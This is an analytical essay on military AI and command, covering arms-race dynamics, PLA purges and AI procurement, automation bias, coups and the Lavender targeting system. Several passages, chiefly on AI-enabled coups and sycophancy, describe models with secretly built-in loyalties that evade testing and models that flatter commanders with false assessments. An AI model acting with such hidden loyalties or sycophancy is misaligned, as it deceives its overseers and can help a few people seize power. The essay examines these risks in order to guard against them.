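Experts disagree about whether armies are likely to be overconfident. Horowitz stresses that armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of their weapons. Scharre accepts that these incentives exist but doubts that they are enough. He notes that the US V-22 Osprey programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem before it caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. One aircraft programme can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a military with strict testing rules can still skip most of its planned tests of a dangerous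 problem. Scharre also points out that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, so armed forces are used to accepting some risk.

### Why neither side can check

In a prisoner's dilemma that two armies play year after year, each could hold back from automating because it expects the other to retaliate if it cheats. This works only if cheating is discovered quickly. For example, say an army scores 3 in a year when both hold back, 4 when it alone automates, and 2 when both automate. Ten years of mutual restraint give it 30. If it secretly automates and its rival finds out after a year and automates too, it gets 4 once and then 2 in each of the next nine years, for a total of 22. If the rival takes six years to find out, the cheating army gets 32. Over the ten years, an army scores more by cheating than by holding back if the cheating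 stays hidden for more than five years.

It might well stay hidden that long. Scharre notes that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Their main concern is AI far more capable than people, but headquarters software is already hard to measure for the same reasons.

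Limits on delegating command to AI are harder to verify than limits on the number of systems, because the same program can recommend an order or issue it, depending on its permissions. An inspector visiting a port headquarters could see an officer approve every fuel convoy, and the next day the colonel could let the software send convoys unless someone objects, with no change visible from outside. To prove that people still decide, the headquarters would have to show a foreign inspector the software's permissions and the records of a secret network, which would reveal how it plans.

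The inspection would also soon be out of date, because the Department of War wants its suppliers to deliver new AI models to its users within 30 days of public release. The model an inspector examined in January might no longer be in use by March.

Governments can reduce suspicion without full proof. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, lists information exchange, limits on military activity and verification among the measures states have used. Scharre recommends costly signals, such as investment in testing. An army could also keep a large trained staff and let foreign observers watch it run an exercise with the planning software switched off. That would prove that its people could command without the software, but not that they do so in practice. In a stag hunt, such a signal might give a rival enough confidence to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would do little,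 because each side gains by automating even if it trusts the other to hold back.

### What the two sides say

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that speed wins. He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, but the term usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

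Hegseth is claiming that the risk of moving slowly is greater than the risk of the software's blunders. If he is right, the United States is in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, not the backfire game. But the public text gives no estimate of either risk. It also covers everything from office chatbots to Agent Network, the department's project for battle-management agents. He is probably right about a chatbot that drafts letters, but the claim needs evidence for software that chooses targets or allocates fuel.

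The strategy is mostly about how fast the department adopts and updates AI, not how fast commanders decide. An army could update its models every month and still have an officer approve every strike. But hurried adoption can make command less reliable without anyone noticing. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute. If these waivers shorten tests, commanders will know less about how often the software fails, just as their superiors encourage them to rely on it.

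The public text claims that the United States already leads its adversaries, but it names no rival country. Michael, the department's technology chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

Chinese military writers follow the American Maven programme closely. In October 2026 Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin analysed it for the PLA's newspaper in *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"), published on 中国军网. They read the Pentagon's decision in March to make Maven permanent as a sign that it had become standing infrastructure for joint command. They credit it with cutting the kill chain to minutes in the Iran campaign. They also claim that it scheduled forces autonomously from a command platform at sea during a US operation against Venezuela.

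That last claim goes further than the Pentagon's public descriptions of Maven, in which people approve the strikes. Zhang and Li write that Maven serves commanders' judgement, but a Chinese officer could still finish the article believing that American command is more automated than it is. In a stag hunt, that mistake could be enough to make China automate its own command.

Zhang and Li also list Maven's weaknesses. They write that its recognition gets much worse under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, that storing so much secret data in one place is a security risk, and that its output can overload commanders and slow their decisions. They don't recommend that the PLA copy it.

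Other Chinese officers do want faster decisions. The Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026), in what appears to be a translated Bloomberg report, describes an article in a leading Chinese defence journal by Major General Zhu, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wrote that the PLA should use algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the same journal, scholars from his university and the National University of Defence Technology made a more modest proposal for software that helps commanders process information and develop plans. Both articles are part of a debate among Chinese officers, and neither is an order to the PLA.

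China's leader Xi Jinping called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" at a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo on 30 July 2026. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he wanted the PLA to build an "intelligent military system" gradually and asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions. The account mentions neither the United States nor a race, and most of it concerns the PLA's modernisation goals for 2027, loyalty to the Party and the fight against corruption.

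### Do rivals really copy each other?

If rivalry drives automation, each side should respond to what the other does. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe a clear case among AI companies. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. OpenAI had disclosed little about its methods, but competitors could see from o1 that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson infer that racing ahead brings only a brief lead because knowledge of AI spreads quickly.

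The argument is persuasive for models but less so for armies. A country can win or lose a war in four months, so a brief lead could still be decisive. A headquarters is also harder to copy than a model. Horowitz estimates that leading in the technology is less than half of what it takes to turn it into military power, since armed forces also need doctrine and new ways of operating. Arbel and Tokson themselves note that leads in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, partly because they depend on know-how that is hard to write down. Running a campaign with AI probably depends on similar know-how.

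Evidence that rival armies copy each other's delegation of command is much weaker. The PLA studies Maven, and Internetua reports that at least seven university laboratories supporting China's military have tried to get advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. This shows interest in American technology, but it doesn't show that China gave software authority to issue orders because the United States had done so. Neither country has publicly acknowledged giving software that authority.

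Maven's early history fits domestic motives better than rivalry. Its first users, special operations troops in Somalia, weren't fighting a rival that had AI, and Zhang and Li themselves trace the project to slow intelligence work, services that kept their data separate, and long decision chains. Even the V-22's skipped tests had a domestic cause, since the programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

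Scharre concluded in 2021 that military AI was not an arms race under a strict definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending caused by rivalry rather than domestic pressures. He cited an estimate that the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of its defence budget. Spending has grown a lot since then, which weakens that part of his case. But fast growth alone does not meet the definition, because a budget can also grow quickly for domestic reasons.

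Talk of a race may also create the rivalry it describes. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response. They also expect this pressure to lead people to delegate too much to AI agents. Zhang and Li's article offers some support for the first part of their argument, because it treats an American administrative decision about Maven as a military milestone. Confirming that part would require Chinese budget or planning documents that cite such decisions as reasons for action, and those are secret.

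Domestic motives probably start most of these programmes, and fear of a rival then makes them hard to slow down. An official who wants six more months of testing has to justify the delay when nobody can measure the rival's progress. Command itself may still change slowly. Scharre told podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that competition could eventually push people out of decisions, but that he expected it to take decades for combat to become too fast for human thinking. Armed forces could give AI minor permissions, such as moving fuel or drones, much sooner.

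### When slower command wins

A slower side can sometimes use a faster enemy's bad decisions against it, although Work assumed in his question that such an enemy would still be a problem. Suppose the defenders' software at the port responds to any approaching boat within seconds, while the attacking commander makes one decision a day. For three nights the attackers send empty boats towards the headland. Each time, the software moves launchers out of hiding and fires at some of the boats. By the fourth night the attackers know where the launchers are hidden, and the defenders have fewer missiles.

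An enemy can exploit command software that reacts quickly and predictably. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that armed forces gain an advantage by steering opponents into predictable behaviour. She mostly favours machine speed and thinks that tempo now brings more advantage than waiting for countries to agree on norms. But her argument implies that a fast headquarters is vulnerable if its enemy can trigger its decisions. She also wants the Pentagon to measure decision quality and to shift authority between people and machines as escalation risk changes.

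Slow adoption is risky too. Horowitz recalls that Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles even though the technology was mature, and he cites research suggesting that the delay hurt their army's performance. The Union still won, helped by its larger population and industry. A side that adopts more slowly needs similar reserves, because it has to survive the enemy's first moves and still have enough weapons to exploit the enemy's mistakes.

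That suggests a way to resist the pressure without inspecting anyone's software. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. The same logic should apply to conventional command. An army with spare headquarters, well-hidden launchers and subordinates who can act without orders loses less by being slower. Software that speeds up a human staff also helps, provided the staff still check its work.

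In the earlier example, suppose the penalty for blunders is 4, but these preparations cut the penalty for being the only slow side from 6 to 3. Against an automated rival, the army now scores −3 if it holds back and −4 if it automates. Against a human-led rival, it still scores 0 if it holds back and −2 if it automates. The army does better with human command in both cases, so it no longer needs to know which choice its rival will make.

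Weaker countries are less able to do this because they can't afford as many spare headquarters or missiles. Horowitz suggests that nuclear powers that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting, and Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about states that are losing ground. A strong army that keeps people in charge may therefore face a weaker enemy that has automated its command because it can't risk waiting.

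## Why might political leaders prefer machines to their own generals?

A leader may also automate command because he fears his own officers, since any army able to defend a government could also overthrow it. Rulers with this fear often promote loyal officers over able ones, split the army into rival forces, or set officers to watch each other. These measures, which political scientists call coup-proofing, tend to make armies worse at fighting. Software seems to avoid this trade-off between security and competence. A program can be good at planning without having allies among the troops, and it won't resign in protest or refuse an order unless someone builds it to.

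A leader whose generals are loyal but inexperienced needs tools that help them make decisions. If he thinks they are plotting against him, a better planning tool would make them more dangerous, so he needs software that monitors them or lets him do without them. China is the best case to study because its leader, Xi Jinping, appears to worry about both inexperience and disloyalty among his generals.

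### The removals at the top of the PLA

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In 2022 it had six other members, and by January 2026 five of them had been removed or put under investigation. Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* lists Li Shangfu, a former defence minister; He Weidong, a vice-chairman; Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work; and, most recently, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang was the most senior officer in China and had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Liu ran the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. The Defence Ministry announced on 24 January that it was investigating both.

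That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career investigating other officers and has never commanded troops in the field, according to Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026).

The official charges are largely about loyalty. The PLA's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of betraying the Communist Party's trust and damaging its absolute control of the armed forces, according to ABC Color's *China formaliza la salida de dos altos mandos del órgano dirigente militar* (2026). When the Party expelled Zhang in September, it also accused him of forming factions and taking bribes for promotions. Outsiders can't check these charges. Some analysts think the two men had argued with Xi about how quickly the PLA could learn to fight as a joint force.

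Lim wrote in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and that his failure to do so suggested he could tolerate the vacancies. The committee met in late October. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the Party's main decision-making body, but the commission still had only two members afterwards, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. This fits Lim's reading, though Xi may not have found anyone he trusts. Head Topics' Japanese report *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ* (roughly, "Five top Chinese military leaders purged, leaving vacancies and paralysis") says the Party has also expelled two men who had run Xi's military office, one of whom had worked for him since the 2000s.

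The PLA has also complained openly about its officers' competence for years. Its writers use "peace disease" for the habits of an army that hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. But armies do exaggerate their faults to get more training, so we can't infer from these phrases how many officers fit them.

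In *Peace Disease*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) found that the PLA had become more competent in almost every area. But they expect the purge of operational commanders to hurt the PLA in a war, and they can't tell whether the replacements are good at fighting or only loyal.

### Is China buying AI to replace its officers?

The strongest evidence that China's leaders want AI to make up for their officers' weaknesses is what the PLA has tried to buy. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China's AI Arsenal*, drew on thousands of the PLA's published requests to suppliers, many of them for software that helps commanders make decisions. They conclude that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use such software as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".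 This concern is mostly about competence. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises loyalty more directly, suggesting that if corruption persists at high rank, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass officers who might be disloyal.

Both claims are about what might happen, and a purchase request rarely shows why an army wants something. The US armed forces are buying similar planning and targeting software without having lost most of their high command, and Bresnick and colleagues point out that some of the Chinese requests closely resemble American programmes. The requests examined in *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, date from 2023 and 2024, before the investigation of Zhang and Liu. So the purges can't have started China's interest in command software, although they may have made it more urgent.

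Lim goes further and sees the same distrust behind both the purges and the turn to AI. To test part of this idea, he collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and searched their full text for Chinese terms about AI, command and Party control. He then counted articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

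| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| affirming articles as a share of AI coverage | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The bottom row, calculated by division, shows that the newspaper has insisted on human command slightly more often than the growth in AI coverage alone would explain. Lim also found that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of those that affirm human authority barely changed. The PLA has kept repeating its position as its interest in AI has grown, which is weaker evidence of alarm than the jump from 45 to 153 suggests.

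The articles mostly argue that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Arguments about operations outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to 1. Lim infers that the PLA has never publicly accepted replacing commanders with machines, and that Xi would be imposing this against the PLA's stated view.

The study has clear limits, most of which Lim states himself. It counts phrases, so an article that repeats a slogan in its last line counts as much as one that argues the point at length. Everything in *PLA Daily* has official approval, so the counts show what the institution is willing to print, not what officers believe or what Xi intends. An army planning to automate its headquarters might also print more reassurance. The link between the purges and AI is Lim's interpretation. It is plausible, but he cites no document in which Xi or anyone near him gives distrust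 of the generals as a reason to buy AI.

The newspaper has also printed the opposite view. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. Some writers predicted that AI would first advise commanders, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions in battle. They thought AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders, and cited its high scores in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad. Such scores are weak evidence of skill in command, where problems are unclear and an enemy is trying to mislead the commander. Others held that people would remain decisive, which fits the pattern Lim found across a much larger sample.

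### The "AI commander" in Shijiazhuang

The PLA has put software in supreme command, but only in simulations. In 2024 a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing described a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the software was the supreme commander in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. It could spot new threats, change the plan and learn from defeats without human intervention. It had no authority outside the laboratory, because only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

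The team built the software because simulated campaigns need someone to make decisions when the plan goes wrong, and the PLA has too few senior commanders to sit through hundreds of runs. It replaces generals because they lack the time, and there is no sign that it was meant to guard against disloyalty. It is also separate from the "digital chief of staff", which advised human officers in the simulated beach landing.

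Jia's team wanted the virtual commander to behave like a person, faults included. It searches its memory for a similar situation and settles for a workable plan instead of looking for the best one. The team capped its memory, so it must discard old knowledge to store new. They could also adjust its personality. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* gives the examples of Peng Dehuai, who took risks against American forces in Korea, and Lin Biao, who planned cautiously.

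An adjustable setting for a machine's boldness makes sense for research, where a planner may want to compare how an operation would go under a bold general and a careful one. In a real headquarters, whoever controlled that setting would decide how much risk the army took. Leaders now influence this by choosing generals, but those generals have opinions of their own.

Simulations could also help build a machine to command real operations. Nouwens notes that they train officers who have never fought and produce data for an eventual "command brain", though PLA researchers think one is a long way off. Press accounts of the virtual commander do not compare it with human generals.

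### Frightened officers and flattering models

Replacing distrusted generals with software could fail because the software would depend on reports from the officers who remain. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready even if it isn't.

Suppose a brigade has 70 working trucks out of 100, and the company, battalion, brigade and division headquarters each raise the figure they receive by 5%. The software then receives a figure of about 85 (70 × 1.05⁴) and plans for 15 trucks that don't run. Each lie was small, and the headquarters didn't need to coordinate. An experienced general might know that this division always exaggerates, or telephone someone who would tell him the truth.

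False reporting is a problem in the PLA. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, proficiency reports, and logistics and maintenance records among the results of corruption. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that reluctance to give Xi bad news, combined with overreliance on AI, could lead to misjudgements like Russia's in Ukraine.

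Lim looked for signs that the PLA connects false reports with its AI plans. He found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles on AI and data quality, with the yearly count rising from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The newspaper also discusses fabricated data more often than it used to. But he found no article saying that officers frightened by the purges were corrupting the data on which military AI would rely. Perhaps nobody at the newspaper has noticed, but more likely nobody can print it because it would blame Xi's own campaign. Officers may discuss the problem in private, but they can't write doctrine about it because they aren't allowed to name it.

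The problem affects some kinds of software much more than others. A model that looks for ships in satellite images doesn't use readiness reports, as Lim acknowledges. Software could even catch some of the lies by comparing the number of trucks a brigade reports with the fuel it draws and the distance its vehicles travel. A leader who wanted the truth might therefore gain more from software that audits his officers than from software that replaces them. However, the officers would learn what it checks and could leave engines running to burn the expected amount of fuel.

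Even with accurate data, the software may produce the answers the leader wants to hear. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. The resulting bias toward agreeing with the user is called sycophancy. In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* article called it a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). The article warned that models could endorse obvious errors, distort assessments to support a decision already made, and leave out the alternatives, and that more miscalculations and losses would follow.

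A leader might ask whether his army can take a port in ten days and make it clear that he hopes the answer is yes. A frightened general says yes to keep his job. A sycophantic model may also say yes, and supply a timetable, because its training rewarded agreement. The model's answer looks like an independent second opinion, but it isn't independent if the model drew on the general's readiness reports.

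Flattery by software is probably easier to fix than flattery by people. Testers can ask a model the same question in fifty different tones and count how often the answer changes. A staff can have one copy of the model argue for a plan and another argue against it, without the career concerns that can inhibit officers. But someone has to want those tests, and a ruler who punishes candid generals may not reward engineers who deliver a candid model. The Party would probably also require any model in its army to be politically reliable. The PLA's newspaper can print a warning about machines that flatter commanders, but it can't discuss why officers might flatter Xi.

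### Officers' consent as a check

If the software did work, a leader would have less need of officers' consent. Officers have sometimes stopped rulers and plotters from using an army against its own country by withholding that consent. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building for the men trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The leadership replaced and imprisoned him, and the army went in without him.

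*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do those people's work would remove this need. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The people who build a system could give it a hidden loyalty to themselves, and testers could fail to find this before the armed forces adopt the system. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into their opponents' computers.

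This argument is mainly about future systems that can do most of what people do. Today an automated headquarters would still send its orders to human pilots, gunners and drivers, who could refuse. To remove the need for their consent altogether, a leader would need machines to carry out the orders as well.

Automating only the staff would still weaken the check, because staff officers see how the orders fit together. Suppose one night a company is told to guard a television station, another to close two bridges, and a third to escort a bus from the parliament to an airfield. Each order looks reasonable to the captain who receives it. An operations officer who sees all three would probably realise that they add up to a coup. If software writes and sends the orders, there may be no officer who sees them all.

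An unlawful order is also more likely to fail when more people have to carry it out. Suppose it succeeds only if everyone who handles it complies, and each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The order then has an 81% chance of succeeding with 2 people, about 35% with 10, and about 0.5% with 50. Real officers watch what others do, so they are more likely to comply or refuse together, and a leader can replace those who refuse. Even so, someone planning a coup would have reason to want a small staff.

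The need for officers' consent can also endanger elected governments, since officers carry out many coups. In a country where the army has seized power before, an elected government might reasonably want a staff that can't plot. Automated command would make it harder for generals to overthrow such a government, but it would also help the head of that government cancel the next election.

### Could software refuse?

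However, a leader who replaced his generals with software would depend instead on the engineers who update the models, the technicians who keep the data centres working, and suppliers who can withdraw. Xi would have reason to worry about this, since Head Topics reports that 8 of the 34 Central Committee members removed in October came from state arms manufacturers. He would be replacing generals he distrusts with products from an industry whose leaders he also distrusts. A hidden loyalty built into a model could also be harder to find than a plot among officers.

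This dependence gives everyone else fairly weak protection. The Pentagon found other suppliers after Google left Project Maven and again after its dispute with Anthropic, so a company's refusal may only cause a delay. A delay could be enough to stop a coup, which often succeeds or fails within days, but only if the engineers know what is happening, and they may maintain the system without ever seeing its orders.

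Developers could also build software that refuses unlawful orders. This might work better than relying on people, because a model doesn't fear prison and has no family to threaten. If one model filled all 50 posts in the earlier example and reliably refused, the order would fail every time. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so 50 of them give close to one chance of refusal, not 50. Anyone who can retrain the model or replace it with an obedient version can quickly remove the whole check.

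It is also hard to specify what the software should refuse. During a coup, both sides usually claim to be the lawful government, and a model might have to choose between a president who has suspended parliament and a parliament that has dismissed the president. A model that refuses too readily may ignore a legitimate order in the middle of a war, and commanders will demand one that refuses less. Developers could start with narrow rules, such as refusing any order to move armed forces against the country's own legislature or courts.

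Logs are the most practical of these protections. Software can record every order, who requested it and who changed its permissions, whereas a general can give a spoken order that leaves no record. A log helps only if the person it incriminates can't delete it, so a court or a parliamentary committee should hold a continuously updated copy. Even then, a log would be less likely to deter someone who expected to succeed and soon control the courts.

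### What changes in a democracy

Davidson and colleagues think that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. Elected leaders have less reason than Xi to want one machine in place of many generals. They can dismiss officers openly, and journalists and legislators give them other ways to find out whether the army is ready. But democracies have more to lose from replacing generals with a machine, because in a crisis their safeguards may depend on how soldiers behave for a few hours. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down that night. Software that carried out the same orders without delay might have closed the building before they could enter.

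Generals in a democracy are not supposed to have a veto over policy. If an elected government lawfully orders an unwise operation, officers may argue or resign, but they are expected to carry it out. The check worth keeping is therefore their refusal to obey unlawful orders, above all orders to use the armed forces at home against political opponents. Such a narrow check is easier to protect, because a government could automate fuel deliveries and the choice of weapons abroad and still require several human officers to approve any movement of armed units inside the country.

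Control over the software has to be divided as well. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. In a headquarters, this would mean that neither the president's office nor the company that built the software could change its permissions without another institution's agreement. Getting that agreement would take time. China's armed forces already divide command between a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues expect that arrangement to slow decisions and cause confusion in battle. A democracy could limit the delay by requiring the extra approval only for changes to what the software may do, not for ordinary orders.

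Leaders could misuse the fear of such coups. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that leaders who took the danger seriously might install their own allies to supervise the AI companies. A president could present this as a safeguard against disloyal engineers, much as Xi presents his purges as a defence of the Party's control over the army. That claim would be more credible if the president also let the opposition's representatives see the audits.

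## Does a person who approves each decision still command?

Requiring several officers to approve an order is no safeguard if they approve whatever appears on their screens. The Pentagon's rule that people must select every target has the same weakness, because an officer who clicks "approve" has the authority to decide but may not be able to use it.

### What real approval takes

If the software at the port proposes a strike on the truck beside the ice plant, the officer needs time to look at the evidence. He also needs information from outside the software's file, such as a fresh drone pass or a call to a patrol that can see the ice plant, because if he relies on the file alone, he will repeat any mistake in it. He has to be able to tell a launcher from a fishing truck. And he has to be able to refuse without harming his career, even on a day when his general has promised the government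 a thousand strikes.

If one of these is missing, his approval may be only nominal, in that he still signs the orders but the same ones would go out without his review.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Press reports put the first day of the Iran campaign at about a thousand targets, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewers can spend longer than that on each target, because several can work at once and they can begin before the war starts. If 20 reviewers were always on duty, which would take about 60 people in eight-hour shifts, there would be 28,800 minutes of review time a day, or about 29 minutes per target.

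| Targets per day | Time per target if one person reviews it | Time each if three people review it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | under 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

A reviewer who has 29 minutes can ask for another photograph, but one who has two minutes can do little more than check that the coordinates match the name of the target.

Hurried reviewers probably miss more errors, and this matters as much as the number of targets:

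errors acted on = targets × error rate × share of errors missed

| Targets | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 20% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 60% | 150 |

The reviewer numbers and the rates are illustrative. In this example, five times as many targets lead to fifteen times as many mistaken strikes, and poorer checking accounts for 100 of the 150. To get back to 10 mistaken strikes at the faster pace, the reviewers would have to miss only 4% of the errors while spending a fifth of the time on each target.

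### What the experiments found

People also miss errors even when they have time, because they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

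*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice from a "team member" after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

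Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little experience feel they understand AI but don't yet know its limits.

These differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since part of the skill is taking good advice. The 16% is also a statistical estimate for the far end of the scale, where there were few participants. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

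In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds, against 23% for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, but whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and suggest that military education may help explain why.

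A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice. In the larger experiment too, people who did better in practice changed their answers less often.

If skill is what protects people, a headquarters that automates its routine work may slowly lose that protection. Officers learn to judge a target file by building many of them, and software now does much of the building. An officer who joins a targeting cell in 2030 may have approved thousands of files without building one, which would make him more like the civilians than the cadets. This is an inference, because neither experiment followed people as they lost a skill.

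The experiments also probably make people look more careful than they would be in a headquarters. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the yellow box first. Nobody was waiting for participants to finish. Both experiments measured whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed that a warning was missing.

Better software helps less than one might expect, because reviewers tend to miss more of the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the earlier example, suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, but reviewers miss 60% of errors instead of 20% because they now see them so rarely. They would then act on 12 errors per 1,000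 targets, up from 10. If the update cut the error rate to 1% and reviewers still missed 60%, they would act on 6, so a large enough improvement would still reduce the number of errors they act on.

### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because units habitually left the system on its automatic settings. The organisation had taught the people at the consoles to accept the machine's classification.

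The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. More trust in the system would have saved the passengers, so telling officers to distrust software can't solve the problem. They need to know when it is likely to be wrong and have another way to check.

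### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claims about review times concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers and shared it with The Guardian. The officers said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army approved it for wide use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it.

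One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". +972 reported that the check was often just to confirm that the target was a man, which would catch very few of the 3,700.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 60 targets takes 20 minutes a day, so on this account a shortage of hours can't fully explain such short reviews. Another officer defended the practice by saying that in wartime it wasn't worth spending time on a junior militant, so one accepted the software's margin of error. More reviewers would not have changed that, because his superiors had already decided how many mistakes they would tolerate.

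The Israeli army replied that some of the claims were baseless and that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders accepted was what mattered.

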